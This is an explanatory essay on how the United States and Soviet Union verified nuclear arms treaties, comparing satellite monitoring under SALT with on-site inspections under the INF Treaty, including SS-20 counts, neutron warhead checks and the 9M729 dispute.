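# What on-site inspections added beyond satellites and other remote intelligence

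## Verification by satellite alone, 1972 to 1986

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. For the next fourteen years, each side checked on the other from outside, using cameras in orbit, radars that tracked missile tests and antennas that picked up radio signals. American and Soviet inspectors first entered each other's missile bases in 1988, and such visits continued, with one short break, until 2020. The satellites kept operating throughout, which raises the question of what the visits added. People who want international rules on artificial intelligence, including Baker (2023) in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, have recently studied the nuclear record to learn how states might check compliance with such rules.

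A strategic weapon is one that can reach the other superpower's homeland. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, defined intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) as land-based missiles with a range above 5,500 kilometers, the shortest distance between the northwestern Soviet border and the northeastern border of the continental United States. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers are also strategic weapons. A missile's launcher may be an underground silo, a tube in a submarine's hull or a large truck. Under its nose cone, a missile carries one or more reentry vehicles, each a cone that brings one warhead down to a target. Reentry vehicles that a single missile can send to separate targets are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs).

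Diplomats called monitoring from outside a country "national technical means" (NTM), a term they deliberately left vague. *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), a RAND Corporation analyst's conference paper that the US government released only in 2025, traces the phrase to test-ban talks in 1961, where negotiators spoke of "existing means of detection." By 1963 this had become "national technical means." The Soviet side introduced the word "technical," which could mean a great deal or very little.

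Three further tools need the other side's cooperation. In a data exchange, each government periodically declares the numbers, types and locations of the weapons a treaty limits. A notification reports a change in those data, such as a missile leaving its base. In an on-site inspection, one side's inspectors visit the other side's facility under agreed rules on notice, access and equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a background paper for the US Congress, states would run their satellites and radars even without a treaty, but inspections exist only because a treaty provides for them.

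Collecting facts with any of these tools is called monitoring. Verification is the later judgment of whether those facts show compliance. Analysts sort and compare the sensor data, and political leaders then decide whether an ambiguous activity breaks the treaty and whether it matters. No treaty is fully verifiable, and governments have rarely asked for that. They have mainly wanted to detect militarily significant violations, meaning cheating large enough to change the military balance before the other side can respond. Two hundred extra missiles might qualify, but a single one hidden in a shed would not.

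### The sceptical claim and the claimed benefits

Many people who know the history well doubt that inspectors found out much. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, a proposal for arms control by satellite from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, grant that visits give a fuller picture of the other side's forces, but write that they "rarely uncover direct treaty violations." They consider a government's refusal to cooperate or explain itself a better sign of cheating. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), the host issues the visas, provides the transport and decides which of perhaps hundreds of buildings are open, so inspectors see only what the host is willing to show or unable to hide, and only on one day. A decade before the first missile inspection, Perry also thought that a visit announced in advance might not reveal much that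 the host was anxious to conceal.

On this view inspectors mainly confirm what the satellites have already shown. The people who value inspections make four claims against it.

The plainest benefit of a visit is ground truth, meaning facts established by direct observation at the site, which analysts can use to check their remote estimates. Inspections also deter cheating. According to the Congressional Research Service, a government that expects scrutiny has to build or alter facilities to hide forbidden weapons, which makes cheating more expensive, and it can train less with hidden weapons and trust them less. Inspections also add predictability, because a military staff that knows roughly what the other side has, and expects to keep knowing, need not plan for the worst case. Finally, inspections put officers of two hostile militaries in regular contact and oblige their governments to resolve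 problems together. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts of the 1991 START treaty thought this habit of cooperation was the main reason to continue its inspections.

A short list of violations caught on site cannot decide between the two views, because the list would be short whether inspectors were useless or had deterred cheating. The better test is what each side would have known and done without inspectors. For detection, suppose remote intelligence would catch a certain kind of cheating with probability *p*, and inspectors would catch it with probability *q* when remote intelligence had missed it. Together they catch it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*, so inspectors add (1 − *p*)*q*. As an illustration, if satellites have a 95 percent chance of finding an illegal missile silo and inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding one the satellites missed, inspectors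 add 4.5 percentage points. If satellites have a 5 percent chance of detecting extra warheads under a nose cone and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting those the satellites missed, inspectors add 47.5 points. They add more in the second case, even though they are worse at that job, because the satellites miss far more.

Baker finds no known major failure of detection under the strongest arrangement the two superpowers used, that of the later treaties with inspections. But that arrangement combined satellites, declarations and visits, so its success cannot show how much each contributed. Separating out the contribution of inspections requires a period when verification relied on satellites alone.

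### What the satellites could count

Silos are about the easiest military objects to find from orbit. Morić and Korda note that an American Minuteman silo is a hole some 80 feet deep and 25 feet across, and that digging one leaves about 40,000 cubic feet (1,100 cubic meters) of earth beside it. Silos are built in large groups, usually far from cities, and their construction needs heavy equipment. Missile submarines and bombers are harder to follow once they move, but they are large and come from a small number of known shipyards and assembly plants. A photograph of a submarine also shows how many launch tubes it has.

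So the defenders of SALT had a strong case on launchers. Perry, who was no enthusiast, judged that NTM could confirm the total number of launchers, the number of the largest Soviet ICBMs, new silo construction and missile tests. The congressman Les Aspin (1979), in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, argued that American surveillance was ample to detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating. Paul R. Bennett, in an article defending SALT II that survives in the CIA's files, claimed that the cameras could pick out a golf ball. No public evidence supported that claim. He also observed that critics of SALT generally skipped the subject of counting launchers, which seems plausible, since they had stronger objections to make elsewhere.

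Satellites could not photograph what was under a roof or a cover. A picture of a silo showed that a launcher existed but not how many spare missiles were in storage, and neither side could count the other's stockpile. Mobile missiles travelled in sealed canisters on trucks, so a picture showed the truck and perhaps the canister, but not the missile. Perry thought that satellites might be able to verify a total ban on mobile ICBMs but were unlikely to verify a numerical limit on them, because one sighting would reveal a violation of a ban, while checking a limit required a complete count.

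Warheads were harder still to verify. According to Perry, NTM's ability to distinguish a missile with several warheads from a similar missile with one was "nonexistent," as was its ability to detect when a crew replaced a single warhead with several. A missile's outside dimensions also could not reveal its accuracy, the hardness of its silo or how quickly a crew could reload it. He also complained that most public estimates of satellite performance gave little weight to bad weather, darkness, equipment failure and the gaps between passes, and hardly discussed deliberate deception.

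Inspectors would have shared some of these blind spots. A cruise missile flies like a small unmanned aircraft, and adding 15 or 20 centimeters of fuselage for fuel can double its range from 650 to 1,300 nautical miles. Perry concluded that no feasible inspection could establish a cruise missile's range. In the formula above, both *p* and *q* were close to zero, so inspections would have added almost nothing.

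### Rules for things a camera can see

The negotiators knew all this and wrote the treaties accordingly. Under the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of the first SALT accords that dealt with offensive weapons, neither side could start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972. The agreement capped submarine tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and above a lower baseline (656 and 740) each new tube had to replace an old launcher. A country had to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials, which take place in open water. No article limited the number of missiles, so a country could build as many as it liked and keep them in warehouses. The theory was that a missile without a launcher would be of little use when war broke out.

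The weakness in that theory is that a crew might fire one missile and then load another. Under SALT II, each side agreed not to store more than one missile per launcher at its launch sites, not to supply deployment areas with more missiles than normal maintenance and training required, and not to develop or test equipment for rapid reloading. The size of the stockpile remained unknown, but the rules were meant to make it irrelevant by keeping spare missiles far enough from the silos that moving them up would take time and might be noticed.

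The silo's dimensions also served as a proxy for the missile inside. In 1972 the two delegations agreed that modernization could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 percent. SALT II restated the limit as a 32 percent increase in internal volume, which is equivalent to making a round silo 15 percent wider without changing its depth.

Negotiators dealt with warheads through a counting rule, an agreed convention that assigns numbers to a type of weapon so that nobody has to look inside. Satellites cannot see warheads in a silo, but radars can follow reentry vehicles when a missile releases them over a test range. SALT II therefore classified each missile by the test record of its type. If a type had ever been flight-tested with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even those that carried a single warhead. Similarly,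 once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of its type counted as a MIRV launcher, except those at test and training sites. The treaty also named two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where all ICBM launchers counted toward the MIRV total.

These rules determined what counted toward each side's limit of 2,400 launchers and bombers, with the limit falling to 2,250 from 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 could be MIRVed missiles, and no more than 820 could be MIRVed ICBMs.

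A second set of rules capped how many warheads each missile type could carry, again based on past tests. The largest Soviet missile, the RS-20, had flown with ten reentry vehicles, so its limit was ten. A MIRVed missile maneuvers after releasing one reentry vehicle and before releasing the next, and a country could rehearse extra releases by performing the maneuvers without releasing anything. The limit therefore applied to the maneuvers, whether or not a reentry vehicle was released. The rules also barred both sides from fitting existing missile types with lighter reentry vehicles than they had already tested, since lighter ones would leave room for more.

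The American Minuteman III shows what this approach could and could not verify. The United States had tested the missile with seven reentry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three. The test rule alone would have allowed seven, and the Soviet Union obtained an extra American promise to stay at three. The Soviet Union could use radar to watch for a new test with more than three, but its satellites could not have established how many were on the missiles in their silos. For that, it had to rely on the promise or on whatever else it could learn about a fairly open country.

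There was a similar weak spot on the Soviet side. American officials worried that the SS-20, an intermediate-range mobile missile, could be turned into an ICBM by adding a stage. Under SALT II the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing, testing or deploying a related ICBM, the SS-16, and to stop making its third stage, its reentry vehicle and the device for aiming that vehicle. The United States could observe tests from outside, but rocket stages are made indoors, so it had no obvious way to check whether the Soviet Union was still making them.

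If two aircraft looked alike but fell under different limits, the owner had to give them "functionally related observable differences," visible features that show what an airplane can or cannot do. The Soviet Union promised to make such changes within six months to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers. Steps like these to help the other side's remote sensors, known as cooperative measures, also appear outside the treaty texts. Perry cites a 1975 RAND study that, drawing on press reports, described a Soviet commitment to display specialized MIRV-handling equipment next to the silos that received MIRVed missiles, so that American satellites could photograph it.

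This monitoring required a clear view, so both agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's NTM and from using deliberate concealment that impeded verification. Current construction and maintenance practices were exempt, and American officials later felt that the Soviet Union had taken unfair advantage of the exemption. SALT II also banned shelters over silos that impeded verification, and it limited the encryption of telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test. The other side can intercept these to estimate the missile's characteristics. Encryption remained legal except where it impeded verification. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the treaty did not specify which measurements verification required, so the country doing the test decided for itself.

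Under SALT II, the two sides also began, in a small way, to give each other information in writing. They agreed on a data base of their forces in ten categories, such as ICBM launchers and heavy bombers, and were to update it at each session of the Standing Consultative Commission, where they discussed compliance. They also promised advance notice of ICBM launches, except for single launches that stayed within national territory. The data base contained only totals, so a foreign analyst could compare a total with his own count of silos but had no list of individual weapons to look for at a particular base.

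### Whether SALT allowed inspections

Neither SALT agreement provided for on-site inspections. The *Interim Agreement* has eight articles, a protocol and accompanying statements. Article V covers verification in three paragraphs, on the use of NTM, non-interference and concealment. SALT II has nineteen articles and many pages of agreed interpretations. Morić and Korda write that both agreements "included provisions for short-notice inspections of declared facilities," which would make the 1970s a poor example of verification without inspectors, but this appears to be mistaken.

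Other accounts agree with the texts. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) attributes verification to satellites "rather than human physical presence." A State Department history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, describes intensive research before 1972 into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Morić and Korda also write that both countries observed SALT II until 1986 "without the availability of on-site inspections," although the US Senate never ratified it.

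The years from 1972 to 1986 are a nearly pure case of remote monitoring without inspections. In Perry's account, American officials assumed that NTM could provide conclusive evidence of a breach, that the Soviet Union could not hide an expansion of its forces long enough or well enough to threaten the balance, and that Moscow would not seriously try as long as it believed both of these things. The third assumption is that satellites alone would deter cheating, so inspectors can be credited only with any deterrence they added.

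### When the object was plain and its meaning was not

Disputes in this period were seldom about whether something existed. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reviews alleged breaches of SALT I, including the construction of new Soviet silos after the freeze. Satellites had detected the silos, but Moscow said they housed launch control crews and no missiles. The United States closed the matter only in 1977, some four years after raising it. If American inspectors had been allowed to look inside the silos, they could probably have settled the question in an afternoon.

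Inspectors would not have helped with the other major dispute, over heavy missiles, because the fault lay in the drafting of the agreement. In 1972 the Soviet delegation refused to agree on a definition of a "heavy" ICBM, and the American delegation recorded its own definition in a unilateral statement. The Soviet Union then fielded larger missiles, whose size satellites could measure. Asked whether this was a clear violation, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger replied, in testimony that Perry quotes, that one could speak of a violation of "our interpretation of our unilateral statement," and that he was not sure how far this bound the Soviets.

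The best-known case concerned a radar. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, restricted defenses against missiles. Such defenses need very large radars that take years to build, so the negotiators treated these radars as an early sign of a forbidden defense. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward, where they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to direct interceptors over the country behind them. The treaty exempted radars for tracking objects in space.

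In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood some 750 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. The rule covered a radar's location and orientation, and the photographs established both. The building also resembled early-warning radars the Soviet Union was building elsewhere. Moscow replied that the station was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration did not believe this and declared the radar a violation, but a photograph of an unfinished building could not prove its purpose. Some Americans feared that the station would manage a nationwide missile defense in wartime, a more alarming possibility than an early-warning radar in the wrong place.

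In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US House of Representatives, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, tour and photograph the site with their advisers. They found a building that was years from working and had no protection against nuclear blast, which made the wartime role look unlikely. The visit changed little on the legal question, and the administration held to its finding. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Supreme Soviet that the radar had been an open violation of the ABM Treaty. His government had by then agreed to dismantle it.

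The satellites had found the radar four years before the visit, long before it could operate, so the visitors contributed nothing to detection. They did narrow the range of things it might be to less alarming possibilities. A government that wanted to make an impression had invited them once, and they had no treaty right to return. The episode is therefore weak evidence for what a routine inspection can do, but fairly good evidence for the value of satellites, although four years of accurate photographs did not get the violation corrected.

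### Why Moscow refused, and what changed

From 1946 to 1970 the United States insisted in every negotiation on some form of on-site inspection, and the Soviet Union nearly always answered that inspection before general and complete disarmament was a cover for espionage. The Soviet Union did make exceptions. Perry records that in 1958 it proposed aerial reconnaissance and observation posts along the line between East and West in Europe, and notes that it did not object in principle to inspections on other states' territory. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Antarctica, where a 1959 treaty allowed inspections that could reveal something about a country's forces only if the treaty had been broken.

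Satellites let the Soviet Union accept arms limits without admitting inspectors, though the Soviets took some time to see this. In 1960 a Soviet writer on international law still called satellite intelligence unlawful. By July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was suggesting to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites might replace inspectors in policing a test ban.

Secrecy was only part of the reason. The journalist John Newhouse, whom Perry quotes, pointed out that the Soviet Union had little to gain from inspecting the United States, because the Americans concealed so little. Even with equal inspection rights, most of the new information would have gone to Washington.

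The United States was less insistent on inspections than it appeared. Some officials argued as early as 1965 that it could verify limits on launchers without them. Paul Warnke, then assistant secretary of defense, suggested publicly in 1967 that Washington rely on its "own unilateral capability," and by the summer of 1968 the government was privately ready to do so. It continued to ask for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet Union ruled them out altogether. Perry doubted that the Americans would have accepted them, because Soviet inspectors could then have gone from silo to silo, tipping up nose cones and studying the fittings. A treaty limiting launchers let both militaries protect their secrets.

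The United States raised its standard for verifying treaties during the 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service, a treaty in the SALT years was "adequately verifiable" if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Reagan administration officials wanted "effective verification," which would also catch violations that brought no military advantage. They thought the Soviet Union had shown it would commit such violations, and they considered them politically damaging. Officials testifying for a treaty described the two standards in much the same way, but the new one strengthened the case for on-site inspections because satellites tend to miss small violations.

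Earlier Soviet governments had been unwilling to let inspectors in. Mikhail Gorbachev took office in March 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in stages, with on-site inspection as part of the plan. In September 1986 the Soviet Union signed the Stockholm Document, an agreement among European and North American states to give notice of large military exercises and allow inspection of them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, dates the first Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection in arms control to 1986 and 1987. Moscow had already accepted a narrow form of it in a 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, but ten years later the treaty was still unratified and nobody had carried out an inspection under it.

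The old Soviet objections to on-site inspections (espionage and the unequal value of access) still applied in 1986, but the new leadership evidently valued agreement more than secrecy. Satellites do not explain the change, because they had improved since 1972, which if anything weakened the case for inspections. American agencies had so little expected the change that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, they had funded relatively little outside research on monitoring sites from within. In late August 1987 American inspectors entered Soviet territory to examine an army exercise with 16,500 troops and 425 tanks. Four months later the two governments signed the treaty that would take inspectors into the missile bases.

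## The INF Treaty: the first inspections compared with intelligence estimates, 1987 to 2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on December 8, 1987. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and gave the two countries three years from June 1, 1988 to destroy the ones they had. Western governments worried most about the Soviet SS-20. According to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, it could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Britain and Spain. It was a mobile missile in a sealed canister, a kind that had been especially hard to count by satellite during the SALT years.

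The two governments exchanged lists of every banned missile and of the sites that held them. In July and August 1988 inspectors visited those sites to check the lists, in what were called baseline inspections. Later teams watched the host's crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the emptied bases had closed. After that, each side could return to former sites at short notice, 20 times a year for three years, 15 times a year for the next five and 10 times a year for the last five. Inspectors named the site only after landing, and the host then had nine hours to take them there. Up to 30 more inspectors could live outside one former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah, and check what came out of the gates. According to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the two superpowers could carry out more than 340 inspections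 in the treaty's first year, whereas all the signatories of the Stockholm Document together had carried out five under that agreement in 1987.

### What people expected of the inspectors

Arms control specialists were less impressed by the inspections than the public was. *Verification*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, had earlier called the usefulness of on-site inspection "considerably more dubious than many in the West appreciate." In January 1988, as the Senate prepared to open its hearings on the treaty, Thomas Halsted, a former director of public affairs at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, described the inspections as "oversold" in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*. He expected satellites or intercepted signals to prompt any challenge. If the inspectors then found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence, and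 be less confident than before the visit. He put more trust in the Soviet Union's lack of a motive to cheat. It had little reason to hide SS-20s because it could openly build more SS-25s, intercontinental missiles that the treaty allowed and that could hit all the same targets.

Sidney Graybeal, formerly the American commissioner on the body that handled SALT compliance, and Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment published *The limitations of on-site inspection* (1987) in the month the treaty was signed. In *Beware the Trojan Horse of INF ‘Inspections’* (1988), they argued that inspectors supply the most authoritative information when their government has already collected good data by its own means, because the host then finds it harder to manipulate what they see. They considered inspections least reliable where those data are weak. The treaty's first years could test this claim. Graybeal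 and Krepon also recalled that more than 1,000 inspectors had failed to make Germany comply with the Treaty of Versailles after the First World War. They did favor inspections at weapons plants, because these make cheating harder.

Conservative opponents of the treaty thought the inspections did not go far enough. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* had judged that an INF agreement probably could not be verified with confidence. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), a file on the agency's testimony about monitoring the treaty, contains much of the argument. The testimony itself remains secret, but the file includes press clippings and a speech by Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser to Reagan. In one clipping, an opinion writer asked what good it did to inspect the agreed sites carefully when Moscow might be cheating at others.

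A week after the signing, Nitze conceded that the treaty could not guarantee that the Soviets had no INF missile hidden somewhere. Only inspections "anytime, anywhere," with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of that, he said. The administration had wanted such inspections at first but dropped the idea after American intelligence experts, military officers and weapons developers considered what Soviet inspectors might ask to see in the United States. Three weeks before the summit, a White House aide, Colonel Robert Linhard, revived it in a weaker form. In his example, the United States would grant a Soviet request to inspect a Froot Loops cereal factory but could turn inspectors away from any installation on a secret list. The chief Soviet negotiator dismissed the plan, and the two sides settled for inspections at declared sites only.

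Nitze argued that hidden missiles would do the Soviet Union little good, because it could not keep a militarily significant force without testing missiles, training crews and maintaining bases, all of which American intelligence would notice. Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, made a similar argument about testing at the Senate hearings. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, charged that the Soviets were already hiding between 165 and 300 SS-20s. Caspar Weinberger, Carlucci's predecessor, replied that he did not know whether they had more missiles than they admitted, and that nobody had claimed verification would be perfect. General Bernard Rogers, until recently NATO's commander in Europe, opposed the treaty mainly because it removed American missiles that he thought the Soviets feared. He also quoted Kenneth Adelman, a former head of the arms control agency, who thought that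 confidence in Soviet compliance increasingly required more than any verification package could provide. Rogers's article is preserved in the CIA's *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), a briefing file for the hearings. The Senate approved the treaty that spring.

### Three counts of the SS-20

Helms took his figure from a dispute inside the American government, which the New York City Tribune described in early 1988. The Tribune's reports, which are among the clippings in the CIA file, relied on unnamed officials and gave the treaty's critics a lot of space, so their numbers call for some caution. But the Christian Science Monitor also reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had a higher estimate than the CIA.

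| Source of the figure | Date | SS-20 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| State Department and CIA | 1987 | 550–600 |
| State Department and CIA, revised | early 1988 | 700 |
| Draft National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment | early 1988 | 950 |
| DIA | early 1988 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Soviet declaration | November 1987 | 650 |
| Soviet declaration, updated | June 1988 | 654 |
| Destroyed under American inspection | by May 1991 | 654 |

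The highest main estimate was about twice the lowest, although all the agencies used the same satellites. The estimates differed so much because they included spare missiles in storage, which the satellites could not see. The Soviet Union had built the SS-20 so that a crew could fire one missile and load another. The number of missiles deployed on launchers was not in serious dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet SS-20 Force Not Cut, U.S. Asserts* gives the official American figure as 441 in October 1985, and participants in the 1988 debate used the same number. The Pentagon had long assumed at least one spare per launcher, which gives a minimum of 882 missiles. The DIA allowed for others in storage for tests and repairs and reached 1,000 or more. Some analysts thought there were five missiles for every launcher and arrived at 2,250. The Soviet declaration of 650 implied roughly one spare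 for every two launchers, using the American count of launchers.

So the estimates were largely a known number of launchers multiplied by an assumed number of missiles per launcher. According to the Tribune, Carlucci and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed the DIA's director, General Leonard Perroots, to lower his figure at a meeting in January 1988, because a high estimate implied that the Soviets had violated the treaty before it took effect. He reportedly refused because he had seen no new intelligence that cast doubt on the figure.

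The inspectors arrived in July. The Pentagon had set up an On-Site Inspection Agency that winter under Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, a Russian speaker who had been an army attaché in Moscow. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave a few months into the job, Lajoie says his teams had to visit 133 facilities at 117 locations in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia within 60 days. That meant about two inspections a day by an organization that had never carried one out. He divided his people into 20 teams of ten, each with linguists, technical specialists and officers from the American missile units that the treaty was disbanding. They searched every building, shed or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item, and measured the missiles even when they already knew the type.

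Before the signing, a Soviet general told the American negotiators that Moscow would not supply a photograph of the SS-20 because they would never see the missile uncovered. A photograph came by wire on the morning of the ceremony. The Soviets at first also refused to let American inspectors see an SS-20 outside its canister, saying it became unstable there, but they gave way in the baseline inspections. Their crews took a missile out of its canister and separated its two stages. The Americans measured and weighed each stage with their own instruments, and no satellite can weigh a rocket stage. Inspectors and analysts could then use the measurements to recognize an SS-20, or part of one, wherever they had access.

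The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records 117 American baseline inspections. It lists 654 SS-20s as subject to the treaty and 654 as eliminated. The agency took the first figure from the Soviet Union's own updated declaration, so the two are not fully independent. The second is better evidence because American inspectors witnessed the eliminations, the last in May 1991. Across all the banned types, the Soviet Union declared and destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States 846. The inspectors verified the destruction of the missiles but not of their warheads, which the treaty allowed each side to remove and keep.

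These counts show that the Soviet Union had at least 654 SS-20s, so the 1987 estimate by the CIA and the State Department was some 50 to 100 missiles too low. The counts do not show that the DIA's estimate was too high, because the inspectors visited only declared sites. If the Soviets had owned 1,000 to 1,200 missiles and declared 654, they would have had about 350 to 550 at places the inspectors had no right to enter, and every baseline inspection would have had the same result.

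Even the correction to the low estimate came from the data exchange in December 1987, seven months before an inspector saw a missile. The inspections made the declared number believable. Many American analysts distrusted the Soviet government, and they would have argued over its figure if no one could check it. Once inspections were in place, a team of ten might find the extra missiles if the Soviet Union understated the stock at a declared base.

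There are other reasons to doubt the higher estimates. A government planning to hide hundreds of missiles would have had little reason to declare more than the CIA thought it had, though Moscow may not have known what the CIA thought. As far as is publicly known, no hidden SS-20s have turned up since. Even so, Graybeal and Krepon's prediction holds up fairly well for the total stock, because American data on it were weak and the inspections could not make up for that. They were wrong only if their claim also covered the missile itself. American data on what was inside the canister had also been poor, but the inspectors had the object in front of them and settled the matter with a few hours of measurement.

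### Counting warheads with neutrons

The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, which gave inspectors a job that satellites could not do. The SS-25 was also a mobile missile in a sealed canister, but it carried a single warhead, and its range of 10,500 kilometers put it outside the treaty. American negotiators worried that a canister on an SS-25 launcher might contain an SS-20.

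According to the New York City Tribune, American analysts noticed between 1984 and 1987 that garages about ten feet longer were replacing the SS-20 garages at two bases. They concluded that SS-25s were moving in and removed 36 SS-20s from their count. Another theory was that the Soviets had put the old missiles in longer canisters, and remote intelligence could not rule this out. The treaty helped satellite monitoring somewhat by allowing the United States, up to six times a year for the first three years, to demand that the Soviets display all the missiles and launchers at an SS-25 base in the open. But satellite photographs would still show only the canisters, not the missiles inside them.

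Inspectors could measure the difference in the warheads. The plutonium in a nuclear warhead constantly gives off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the missile and the canister wall. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one. But the instrument has to be close by. John Adam, an engineering journalist, pointed out in a Washington Post article about verification technology that the atmosphere quickly weakens a warhead's radiation, and that lead or water could shield it.

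The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two sides made this a routine test. To set a benchmark, a special American team visited two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s, and recorded the neutrons coming from each kind of canister. Soviet escorts confirmed the data on the spot. In December 1989 the two governments agreed on the procedure for later visits. Inspectors at a converted base would set up their equipment outside each canister, and both sides would record the readings and compare them with the benchmark. The missile passed if the reading differed by no more than 50 percent; otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.

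A margin of 50 percent was small compared with the difference to be detected. If all the warheads were alike, three would give off about three times as many neutrons as one, or 200 percent more. Real warheads vary in design, so the team measured actual missiles first instead of relying on a calculation.

The neutron test counted warheads but did not identify the missile underneath them, so an SS-20 fitted with only one warhead might have passed. To partly cover this gap, inspectors could pick one canister at random at the end of the visit and have it opened, whatever the readings showed. If a base had nine canisters and one held an SS-20, a single random choice would find it with a probability of 1/9, or about 11 percent. Over six visits, the probability of finding it at least once would be 1 − (8/9)⁶, or about 51 percent, if the missile stayed where it was.

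The 1989 measurements distinguished the two missiles and served as the standard for the short-notice inspections that followed. The Federation of American Scientists gives no readings from those later inspections, so the published evidence supports the method better than it shows what any one base held. Inspectors still probably added more here than anywhere else under the treaty, because satellites had almost no chance of detecting an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. In the formula from the SALT period, *p* was close to zero, so nearly all of *q*, the inspectors' chance of detecting one, was a gain.

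In early 1988, the intelligence agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s existed, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could say for certain what was in an SS-25 canister. The inspections could therefore do more than confirm what was already known, even though they produced no scandal. In December 1988, after about 150 inspections, Lajoie told a Latvian reporter that the Soviet side was fulfilling the treaty "irreproachably." Both countries used their full quota of 60 short-notice inspections in the first three years.

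### The SS-23s in allied armies

The treaty also banned the SS-23, a shorter-range missile. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, the Soviet Union declared 239 of them and had destroyed them all by October 27, 1989. In 1990, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen, it emerged that armies allied to the Soviet Union had SS-23s of their own, which no inspector had found.

American inspectors had been near some of the missiles held by Soviet allies. In 1988 they visited the six bases in East Germany and one in Czechoslovakia where the Soviet army kept SS-12s and SS-23s, but they had no right to visit bases belonging to the East German or Czechoslovak armed forces. Richter explains that the Soviet Union had wanted a treaty with more parties, so that it would also cover West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The United States insisted on a bilateral treaty to keep strategic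 questions in its own hands. Chancellor Helmut Kohl then promised to scrap the West German missiles unilaterally, but the missiles held by Soviet allies remained outside the treaty and its inspections.

It took another twelve years to destroy all the missiles. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their INF-range missiles in the 1990s. Slovakia followed in October 2000 after much American prodding, and Bulgaria in 2002 with American funding. The governments chose to do this themselves, without INF inspectors.

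This case supports one part of the sceptical argument, that the host shows inspectors what the agreement obliges it to show. The 239 missiles declared matched the 239 destroyed, and inspectors could not tell from that match that more SS-23s existed a short drive away. The case provides little evidence about how well inspectors work at the places they can enter. A team allowed into the right East German garage would have recognized an SS-23 at once, since other teams had been measuring them elsewhere. Nor does it show that satellites did better, although they could photograph East German bases without anyone's permission.

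### The 9M729, after the inspectors had left

The right to inspect expired on May 31, 2001, but the ban on the missiles had no time limit. After that date, the United States and Russia relied on remote intelligence to check compliance, as they had under SALT. Both governments had destroyed their declared missiles years earlier, so the only remaining question was whether anyone was making new ones.

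American intelligence concluded that Russia was violating the treaty with the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the fullest public description in November 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarizes. Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and completed its flight tests by 2015. Coats said the tests appeared designed to disguise the weapon. The treaty allowed a country to test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land at any range if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a distance well over 500 kilometers, then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometers. Either kind of test could look legal by itself, but together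 they gave Russia a mobile, land-based missile with a range the treaty banned.

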